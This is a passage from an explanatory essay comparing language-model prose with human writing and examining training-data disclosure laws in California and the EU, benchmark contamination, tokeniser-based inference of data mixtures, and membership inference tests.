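
The comparison for conversation is weak because Clark and colleagues used film subtitles as the human standard, and film characters rarely explain anything at length. The essays are a better test because models and students answered the same seven assignments, and the researchers used only student essays with high marks. Model and student essays also differed in rare word pairs and in verbs with the wrong kind of subject, though the models' essays showed fewer of the other difficult features than their chats did.

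As a further check, they used a program to translate the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps roughly the same meaning but replaces the wording. Many of the difficult features became less common. Translation favours common phrases, so it would probably make human prose plainer too. The results for Ai2's Olmo family are harder to explain this way. The program changed the base model's text little, the instruction-trained model's text more, and the reasoning model's text about as much as the commercial models' text.

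A newer model can write more like people than its predecessor does. Claude Opus 5.5 used the difficult features less than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of these the difference was clearly more than chance. Developers can apparently reduce these features without making a model worse at code and mathematics, which counts against the idea that strange prose is an unavoidable result of reasoning.

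*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models use a smaller vocabulary than people do and repeat their phrases more. One of the most frequent four-word sequences was "one of the most", which occurred 2,787 times in the models' text and 870 times in a large collection of human writing. This is compatible with the finding that models use more rare word pairs, because a writer can use a few unusual phrases constantly. One of Clark and colleagues' examples of rare wording comes from a sentence in which a test "was verified red", and the model used the phrase four times in one conversation about code.

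### The range of answers

If you ask one person for a metaphor fifty times, the answers will soon repeat. But a chatbot answers millions of people, so its fifty answers should be compared with one answer from each of fifty people.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They converted the answers into lists of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

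The paper's most famous example is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to form two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request are bound to be similar in some ways, as two descriptions of a phone case will both mention phones. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs also had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

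They also repeated the request about time with 15 newer models. The weaver was one of many less common metaphors, not a second main group, but 604 of the 750 answers (80.5%) compared time to a river. The share was 85% after excluding answers that offered several metaphors, and 90% in the original researchers' data from older models. Time was among the least varied of twelve topics, so we shouldn't expect answers about love or food to be as uniform.

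Neither group asked any people for a metaphor about time. The comparison with a river is ancient, and many people would no doubt make it too. We would need a human figure to say how much narrower the models' answers are, though four in five seems high. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The other metaphors are still in the network, so its default answers understate the range it could produce.

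Models also have difficulty imitating other writers' styles. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, a November 2026 comparison of six models, had them write reviews in the styles of particular people. Each model's reviews formed a separate cluster on a map that placed similar reviews close together. Some models' reviews covered a larger area of the map than others', but each model's writing kept distinctive features regardless of whom it was imitating. A two-dimensional map like this loses a lot of information, and Schaeffer and colleagues' warning about seeing clusters in such pictures applies here too.

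The range of a model's answers matters a great deal to researchers who use it to simulate survey respondents, telling it to answer as a retired farmer or a student would. If 60% of a population supports a policy and a model has learnt this figure exactly, 60% of its simulated respondents will support the policy at temperature 1, 69% at temperature 0.5, and 100% at temperature 0. Post-training could have the same effect. With β at 0.25, a reward 0.25 higher for the popular answer would raise its share from 60% to 80%. The simulated poll identifies the majority view correctly in every case, so a researcher who checked only that would miss the error.

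Some evidence of this weakness comes from models that judge text. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate or compare each of many answers. The models' judgements matched the human ones less well where people disagreed with each other, even when the answers were about equally good overall. A model that is a tolerable substitute for the average rater may therefore be a poor substitute for a population whose members disagree.

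Human writing, the standard for this comparison, may itself be changing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that online texts became less varied in their complexity after ChatGPT's release, and that heavier use of language models was associated with a further loss of variety. Something else could have caused part of the change. But if people are starting to write like chatbots, a future study could find that model output has become more like human writing even though the models haven't changed.

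### Readers and Turing tests

Jones and the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen ran a form of the Turing test in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. After five minutes, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Both models were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

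More time didn't help the judges much. In a later experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 with a persona passed as the human 59% of the time.

These impressive results show that people can't reliably spot a machine in a short chat. But if GPT-4.5 were indistinguishable from a person, judges would have picked it as the human half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they were detecting a difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. They tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and a casual manner as signs of a person, and the model with its persona apparently showed more of these signs than the real people did.

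*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland. The researchers had predicted that judges would do better than chance because Finnish language and culture should be harder to imitate. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, which is about what guessing would produce. But with so few games, judges who get two out of three right on average might well have had the same result by bad luck.

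Readers and statistical programs can reach different results because they use different evidence. Reinhart and colleagues trained programs to separate human passages from those of one particular model, and the programs were typically right 93% to 98% of the time. A program can count the participles in 500 words and compare the total with thousands of other texts, while a judge in a chat sees only a few short messages and has no such totals. The programs are less reliable than these figures suggest, since those trained on base models did no better than guessing on scientific abstracts written by an older model.

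The persona also shows that a Turing test is a poor measure of the range of people a model can imitate. A model can pass by convincingly imitating one introverted young person, but a model of how people write would also need to write like people of other ages and professions, such as a grandmother or a doctor.

### Is a difference a failure?

Whether it matters that a chatbot doesn't write like a person depends on what it is supposed to do. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Resembling human text is not among them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance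 on style. Such a document states what a company wants, which may not be what its training rewards. Still, if a model's makers weren't trying to make it write like a person, it would be odd to call the difference a failure.

Some departures from human text are improvements. If 30% of the answers people have written to an arithmetic problem are wrong, a perfect model of those answers would also be wrong 30% of the time. If training rewards right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, and β is 0.25, the formula for post-training gives an error rate below 1%. The trained model is better at arithmetic because it no longer matches what people write. Similarly, if Resnik is right that a faithful model of human text will share its prejudices, a developer who wants to remove them has to make the model less faithful.

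This defence doesn't apply to the findings on style, because the task in those studies was to imitate people. Reinhart and colleagues asked the models to continue a passage in its own style, and Milička and colleagues asked their assistants to do the same. An assistant that puts "tapestry" into a news report has failed to do what its user wanted, so we can say it falls short on faithfulness to human intent without relying on a theory of language models.

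Dense prose is also hard to defend. OpenAI counts strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves as part of human agency, and a correct explanation that readers can't follow does little for that ability. If an assistant's target is what Ruyant calls "appropriate" text, a grammatical, accurate sentence can still misrepresent that target by being hard to read. It does so only if the assistant's makers would disapprove of the sentence when they saw it, as they surely would in some cases. They may also have rewarded such sentences without looking at them.

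Someone who holds the original view, that language models model human language, can reply that these differences don't count against it, because the view was about systems trained to predict text and post-training gives a network another goal. On this reply, a fair test of the view would use a base model.

That seems right but incomplete. The Llama base models do well on this test, though they don't match human language perfectly. A simple classifier could distinguish a Llama base model's text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a classifier that considered combinations of features did better.

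The test is also getting harder to run. It needs a base model, and OpenAI has never released the one behind GPT-4o, so Reinhart and colleagues could not check how post-training had changed it. Text should be sampled at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens, since every other setting alters the probabilities being tested. The base model should also have been trained on human text. Milička and colleagues valued davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, because it came before developers began training on other models' output. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which contains no fallout.

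Most newer base models have no such guarantee. Olmo 3's base model, for example, was trained partly on synthetic text during midtraining. If such a model used "tapestry" more often than people do, it might just be matching the word's frequency in its training text. To find out, someone would have to count how often the word occurs in the corpus.

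## What developers disclose about their training data

An outsider needs a corpus, or a very good description of it, to find out how often "tapestry" occurs in it. In 2020 OpenAI named GPT-3's five sources and published their mixture weights. In September 2026 the company described the data behind GPT-6 Astra in a seven-page document that names one dataset, Common Crawl, and gives no weights.

### From weights to general descriptions

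OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did not explain how the company had assembled the training data, citing competition and the safety implications of such models. Other developers have also become less forthcoming. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late enough to draw the attention of British lawmakers. A passage from Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, lists kinds of data rather than sources: data that the company acquires or generates in the course of its business, data from its workforce, and synthetic data.

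Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored companies with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives one point for each of 100 kinds of information a company discloses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025), covers 13 companies. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36.

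Twenty of the 100 points are for training data. To earn them, a company has to, for example, name its five largest sources of licensed text and of synthetic text, give the mix of languages and subjects, and describe the data well enough for someone else to reproduce them. Most companies scored badly on describing where their data came from and what the data were like. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models.

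The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the change, because the researchers replaced many of the 100 items and made others stricter. They also had less help from companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before, though Writer and IBM raised their scores despite the stricter standard.

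A company that lets people download its model may still disclose little about the model's data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered downloads but averaged only 30 points overall. The type of customer seems to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power.

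### What California asks for

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, whether or not they are free. It requires developers to post documentation on their websites, including a "high-level summary" of their datasets (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that the requirement may also apply to companies that substantially modify someone else's model.

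The summary has twelve categories. Four describe the datasets: their sources or owners, how they serve the system's purpose, roughly how many data points they contain, and what types they are. Four more concern other people's rights: whether the data include copyrighted material, purchased or licensed material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information. The other four cover how the developer cleaned the data, when it collected them, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. None of the twelve covers what share of the data comes from each source or language.

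OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* touches on nearly all of this in under 300 words, which cover all the company's systems. It states that the datasets contain "trillions of tokens", that some of the data "may be protected by copyright", and that OpenAI processes them with "a variety of techniques", but it names no sources. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is similarly general about sources, and describes the purpose of the data as uniting "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)".

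In its answer about purpose, OpenAI says it uses data to help its systems "better understand human language and the world". This suggests that the world is part of what its models are meant to represent, whereas Ruyant argued that makers who wanted a model of the world would have trained it on data from the world. A sentence in a compliance notice is weak evidence of what engineers intend, but it is at least as strong as the evidence from the name "language model".

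xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenged the law in court. It argued that the law forces it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in violation of the First. According to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, a federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI was appealing as of late October.

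How much xAI stands to lose depends on how strictly one reads "high-level summary". If OpenAI's statement complies, the law requires developers to reveal hardly any secrets. xAI has a stronger complaint if the law requires them to identify their main datasets and who owns them, but in that case OpenAI's statement does not comply.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train any general-purpose model they sell or offer in the EU. They must use the official form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training, including post-training.

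The first part of the form identifies the developer, the model, any existing model it modifies, and the date it went on the EU market. The developer then ticks which kinds of data it used (text, images, audio, video) and a size range for each. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. GPT-3 and Olmo 3 both fall in the middle range. The developer also describes the types of content and the languages, gives the latest collection date, and mentions regional or demographic characteristics if that information is readily available.

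The second part asks about sources, in different amounts of detail:

| Kind of source | What the developer has to give |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, meaning those with over 3% of all public-dataset material of the same kind; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
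| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Pages collected by the developer's crawlers | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; dates; types of website; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data from users | Whether the developer used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced them |
| Anything else, such as text from paid experts | A description in words |

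Small companies can list fewer domain names. The third part covers how the developer respected website owners' refusals and removed illegal content. Quality filters, which removed so much of Dolma 3's source material, are hardly mentioned. A developer that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its "general approach" to choosing that part, but the section on removing illegal content expressly excludes selection meant to make the model more capable.

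The Commission acknowledges that the form does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". Yet it says in the same notice that summaries may help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data, and help researchers to evaluate its limitations. Both tasks are hard without knowing what share of the data each source or language makes up, because a corpus with a thousand pages of Maltese and one with a million could both be described as covering Maltese.

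Open Future, a group that had proposed its own version of the form, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced precise figures for size and composition with broad ranges. The Commission defends the ranges by saying that the Act calls for a "generally comprehensive" summary instead of a "technically detailed" one, and for the Commission to take account of trade secrets.

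### What the published statements answer

The duty to publish began in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. Nobody could be fined during the first year. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules.

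OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is longer than the California statement but discloses little about the composition of the training data. The table compares the disclosures in both documents with those in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and the report on Ai2's Olmo 3, whose corpus is public.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | All OpenAI systems, for California | GPT-6 Astra, for the EU (2026) | Olmo 3 (2025) |
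|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources named? | Yes, five | No | Partly: one dataset | Yes |
| Languages and shares? | Yes: 93% English by word count | No | Partly: languages in general terms, no shares | Yes: almost all English |
| Dates? | Partly: 2016–2019 for Common Crawl | Partly: collection since about 2018 | Yes: crawled data from 2013 to May 2026, some other data up to August | Yes: web pages from 2013 to 2024 |
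| Mixture weights? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Filters? | Yes | No | Partly: types of filter, no thresholds | Yes, with amounts removed |
| Amount of synthetic text? | None mentioned | No | No | Yes, by stage |

The Astra summary says that the data have "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages. It also says that OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models, but doesn't say how much of the data is synthetic.

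The summary departs from the form in two places. OpenAI listed types of website, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", instead of the domain names requested. It also added a third box, "Other", to the yes-or-no question about whether it has licensed data commercially. It ticked that box and explained that its partnerships with third parties may include access to archives.

OpenAI says it crawled the data from about March 2013 onward, but the company was founded in December 2015. Someone else must have collected the earliest pages, yet the form has a separate section for public collections that others compiled.

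Unlike Dolma 3, Astra's training data include over a million hours of audio, some of it conversation. OpenAI used this audio partly as transcripts. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of continuous speech is 9 billion words, or about 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens. But a million hours and 10 trillion tokens are both minimums, so the real share of speech could be much larger or smaller.

Other leading developers do only slightly better or worse, by the standards of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, set out the method behind its grades, which run from A+ to F. The current grades appear in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Some of them are:

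| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The lab found 80 summaries and has graded 64 of them. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI got higher than a C+ for either quality. The lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it could find none, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

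### The first requests from Brussels

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests to the news site Euractiv. Much of her description concerned security, such as how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model.

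The requests address training data mainly through copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the regulators asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission also contacted developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name these developers. A company that ignores repeated requests can be fined, and one that breaks the rules themselves can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

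These powers may get more summaries published, but they won't make developers disclose mixture weights, since the form doesn't call for them. According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office also will not check whether a developer used particular works. OpenAI's summary is a better test of enforcement because it omits the list of domain names that the form calls for.

### Reasons for secrecy

The commercial reason for withholding details is the easiest to believe. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first California statements omitted details about particular datasets, which companies regard as competitively sensitive. Their concern is reasonable because better corpora improved training efficiency more than better training recipes did in Patel and Han's experiments. A rival who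 knew the exact filters and weights could copy gains that took many experiments to find.

But this is a much stronger reason to keep the recipe secret than to withhold a rough breakdown by language. A competitor gains little from learning that about 2% of a corpus is Polish, but the figure would help a Polish hospital choose between models. IBM's score shows that a commercial company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, though the same disclosure might hurt OpenAI, which, unlike IBM, is trying to sell the world's most capable chatbot.

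Developers also withhold their sources to avoid lawsuits, since a list would show copyright holders whom to sue and for what. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one such case, brought by authors, for $1.5 billion. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that breaking California's disclosure law may cost only up to $2,500 per violation, so a developer may rationally prefer to break it.

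In December 2025 OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged California lawmakers not to adopt a stricter rule, which would require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. According to *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025), Gray said that AI companies increasingly work with copyright holders, and that lawmakers should concentrate on particular uses of AI such as deepfakes. Such agreements help The Associated Press, which has one with OpenAI, but not a novelist who has no agreement and wants to know whether she needs one. The fear of lawsuits explains developers' silence very well, but it is a poor justification, because one purpose of the European summary is to help people enforce their rights.

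Privacy and security are better arguments against publishing the training texts than against publishing summaries of them. A corpus may contain somebody's address or medical history, and an attacker who knew which websites a developer was about to crawl could plant text on them. Publishing the share of each language, the proportion of synthetic text or the dates of the sources creates neither risk.

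### Would fuller lists be enough?

One of the three fallacies that Shen and colleagues identify in laws of this kind is the "specification gap" between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. Someone who wants to know whether training data represent a population needs all of the data or a large random sample. California and the EU form require neither. A person checking whether a model's training data include her own writing needs at least a way to look up individual documents.

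The "enforcement gap" is the difference between nominal and accurate disclosure. Campaigners often compare training-data summaries to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues consider food labels a discouraging precedent. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of the products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content, and the agency later stopped such testing. AB 2013 doesn't assign an agency to enforce it. Training-data summaries are also harder to check than food labels, because inspectors can analyse food without the manufacturer's help.

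Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". Few users will read a list of ten thousand domain names, and if every good model relies on the same kinds of data, users who object have no good alternative. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can interpret them. The Dublin lab already does this kind of interpretation, and a standard European form makes its comparisons much easier. The timing of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 summary suggests that the threat of fines had some effect on whether companies published, but less on how much they disclosed.

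Orr objects that even a full list of contents would leave out how and why developers chose them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, for example, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which pages they visit first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr adds that developers write their documentation afterwards and present improvised decisions as a tidy procedure, so readers can't tell where the developers might have decided differently.

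A list of data sources can leave out a lot. An entry for "web pages" in a list of Dolma 3's contents would not show that its developers preferred pages resembling chatbot answers. But knowing the contents is useful even without knowing the reasons for them. Someone who needs a model for Tamil can learn a good deal from how much Tamil the corpus contains, whether or not its developers chose that amount deliberately.

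Developers' reasons for choosing their training text matter most if the makers' norms determine what a model represents, as Ruyant believes. Two companies could then train on identical text and produce models with different targets, because one chose the text as a record of how people write and the other as a set of examples to follow. The instructions each company gave to the people who wrote its filters might reveal this difference, which a complete inventory of the text would not.

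## What can and cannot be judged without seeing the corpus

Outsiders have neither a complete inventory of the leading models' training text nor the instructions for the filters. One might conclude that they can't say what these models represent. The argument goes like this:

1. To say what a model represents, one must know what population of texts its training data sample.
2. To know that, one must know the composition of the data.
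3. The developers of the leading models do not disclose the composition.
4. So outsiders cannot fully check claims about what these models represent.

The conclusion is about what people can know. A model trained on a secret corpus still has a target, just as a photograph without a caption is still a photograph of somebody.

The first premise is true of claims that rely on sampling, such as the claim that a model's word frequencies are evidence of how British people write because its developers collected a fair sample of British writing. Other claims don't need a fair sample. Ladyman and Nefdt judge a model by its predictions, which one can test without knowing where the model came from, just as one can check an anonymous tide table by going to the harbour. And if Ruyant is right that makers' standards determine what an assistant represents, one couldn't learn what the assistant represents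 from the sample.

The second premise is right, but knowing the corpus's composition may not be enough. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose from one release to the next, counts them as disclosing the range of subjects only if they are more specific than "internet data". Even the exact share of each source would not show how the developer chose texts within it. For example, a corpus that is 40% news might contain a random sample of newspapers or one tabloid's archive.

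The third premise is true of most popular models, though developers disclose some facts about the corpus's composition and outsiders can estimate others. A published composition may also be wrong. Shen and colleagues point out that omissions from it are very hard to detect from the trained model, because nobody knows which texts to test for.

The argument is strongest when someone wants to know why a model gave the answers it did.

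### Recall or generalisation

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 test items right, and had memorised the answers to c of them. If it got all the memorised items right, its success rate on the others is

(80 − c) / (100 − c)

With c = 0, the model got 80 of 100 items right, or 80%. With c = 50, it got 30 of the other 50 right, or 60%. With c = 75, it got 5 of the other 25 right, or 20%, so the same published score could come from a strong model or a weak one.

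Counting the test items in the corpus is not enough to find c, because a model can be trained on an item without memorising it. The formula predicts performance on new items only if the memorised items were about as hard as the rest.

Training examples can compromise a test even if they don't copy it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, their term for training examples that pose or solve the same problem as a test item in different words. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contain a program that does this with different variable names and a different method.

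Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its earlier training data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. One post-training dataset also contained exact copies of about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since corrected this. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried developers' published methods for removing test questions, none removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates.

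They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, about the rate they had estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 or 11 points. They had found no duplicates of MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched, so the experiment shows how much contamination can raise a score but doesn't show that it had raised Olmo 3's original MuSR score.

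Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains "shallow generalization" when they don't extend to related tests. The model did more than recall answers, since it had never seen the other half, but it may have learnt only how to do MuSR. The evidence that the gains are limited to MuSR is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related comparison test. If they are right, the formula gives too favourable a result, because training on some items also raises the success rate on the rest.

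The MBPP result seems less worrying. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a programmer who learnt it from somebody else's solution still knows how to do it. Duplicates matter more for contest problems, which are meant to test whether contestants can find the method.

### Missing data or failure to learn

Suppose a model gives wrong answers about Welsh tenancy law. The corpus may contain nothing on the subject, or it may contain plenty that the network failed to learn. Or the network may have learnt the law but fail to produce it in response to the questions asked. A developer needs to know which, because the remedy could be more text, different training or a better prompt.

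Researchers can identify some failures of recall without seeing the corpus. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and separated facts they had not encoded from facts they had encoded but could not recall. The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason first. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of the right answer. This corrected 41% to 49% of the errors in models with at least 3 billion parameters. Some of these corrections may be good guesses, since a person who doesn't know the capital of Australia might still get it from "Can".

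If a model doesn't produce a fact however it is prompted, more prompts won't show whether the fact was missing from the training text or the model failed to learn it. Researchers who have the text can check. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a corpus based on English Wikipedia, with 7.3 million labelled mentions of people, places and other things, and models trained on it. These models did worse than comparable ones mostly because they failed to recall rare facts. They learnt facts better when the text explicitly named the person, place or thing involved, which researchers could not have discovered without the text.

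A model's false answers don't show that the corpus contained falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that pretraining would produce errors even if every statement in the corpus were true. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a network could use to infer them.

### Whose language

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) used 1,813 matched American and British forms to investigate why chatbots default to American English. American forms were favoured in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 post-training datasets it examined. British forms were also harder for ten models to predict, and models usually wrote American English when the prompt didn't specify a variety.

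With a closed model, the user can observe only the last of these. She can't tell whether its developer collected mostly American text, used filters that favoured it, or trained the assistant to prefer it. The open data show whose English the corpora contain, but not how much each stage contributes to the habit, because every stage favours American text.

### Inferring the mixture from the tokeniser

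Outsiders can learn something about a secret corpus from the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Developers often publish it so that customers can work out what a request will cost.

Most developers build their tokenisers by byte-pair encoding. A program splits a large sample of text into single bytes, which in English are mostly letters, and joins the most common pair of neighbours into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. The ordered list of merges records which pair was the most common at each step. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use this order to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in the sample.

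Suppose a tokeniser's developer used only English prose and computer code, and three pairs occur at these made-up rates per thousand pairs:

| Pair | English prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 27 | 8 |
| two spaces | 0 | 40 |
| "i" and "n" | 24 | 10 |

Let a be the share of English. If the first merge was "th", this pair was at least as common in the mixture as two spaces:

27a + 8(1 − a) ≥ 40(1 − a)

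So a is at least 54.2%. If the second merge was two spaces, they were at least as common as "in":

40(1 − a) ≥ 24a + 10(1 − a)

So a is at most 55.6%. Two merges have narrowed the share of English to between 54% and 56%. Hayase and colleagues compare each of thousands of merges with all the pairs it beat, and find the mixture that fits best. They measure the rates in their own samples of each kind of text.

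They tested the method on tokenisers they had trained on known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because the different kinds share most of their vocabulary. The method also needs the right samples. With ten languages, the error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when they measured the rates on Wikipedia but had trained the tokenisers on other web pages. It also rose when they left out some of the languages in the mixture.

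When applied to published tokenisers, the method estimated 39% non-English text for GPT-4o and 3% for GPT-3.5. It estimated 63% code for GPT-3.5 and 58% for the first Claude models.

These figures describe the text used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that Llama's training data were about 82% web pages and 4.5% books, but Hayase and colleagues estimated 11% web pages and 23% books for its tokeniser. They suspect that Meta built the tokeniser from different text. Some developers also reuse all or part of another group's tokeniser. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list are copied from GPT-3.5's, so they are evidence about OpenAI's data. An early OLMo model reused the tokeniser of GPT-NeoX, which another group had built from the Pile, so that tokeniser is not evidence about OLMo's corpus.

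Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, estimate how common each token is from its number in the vocabulary, since earlier merges get lower numbers. They then add up these estimates by category to estimate the corpus's mixture. They tested this on SmolLM, one of the few models whose tokeniser and corpus are both published. Their estimates of its mixture had an average relative error of about 6%, compared with 9% for Hayase and colleagues' method. They say they can't check their estimates for ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek because those corpora are unpublished. Several of the researchers work for the Alibaba team that makes Qwen.

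Developers can also stop publishing the evidence, such as a tokeniser's list of merges. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) shows that a tokeniser can work without this list. According to Hayase and colleagues, Anthropic kept its whole tokeniser private from Claude 3 on.

### Testing whether a text was in the data

A novelist may care more about whether the corpus includes her book than about its overall mixture. One can try to infer this from the model's behaviour with a membership inference test, which usually checks whether the model predicts a text unusually well.

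Early membership tests seemed to work well, but one benchmark used to evaluate them could be solved without consulting a model. The task in this benchmark, WikiMIA, was to distinguish Wikipedia articles written before 2017, which the models had probably seen, from articles written after the start of 2023, which they couldn't have seen. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tried the task with a simple program that counted words. It caught 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging only 5% of the newer ones, far better than the best membership test. The program only had to recognise when an article was written. *SoK* (2024) found strong differences of this kind between seen and unseen texts in all six datasets it examined.

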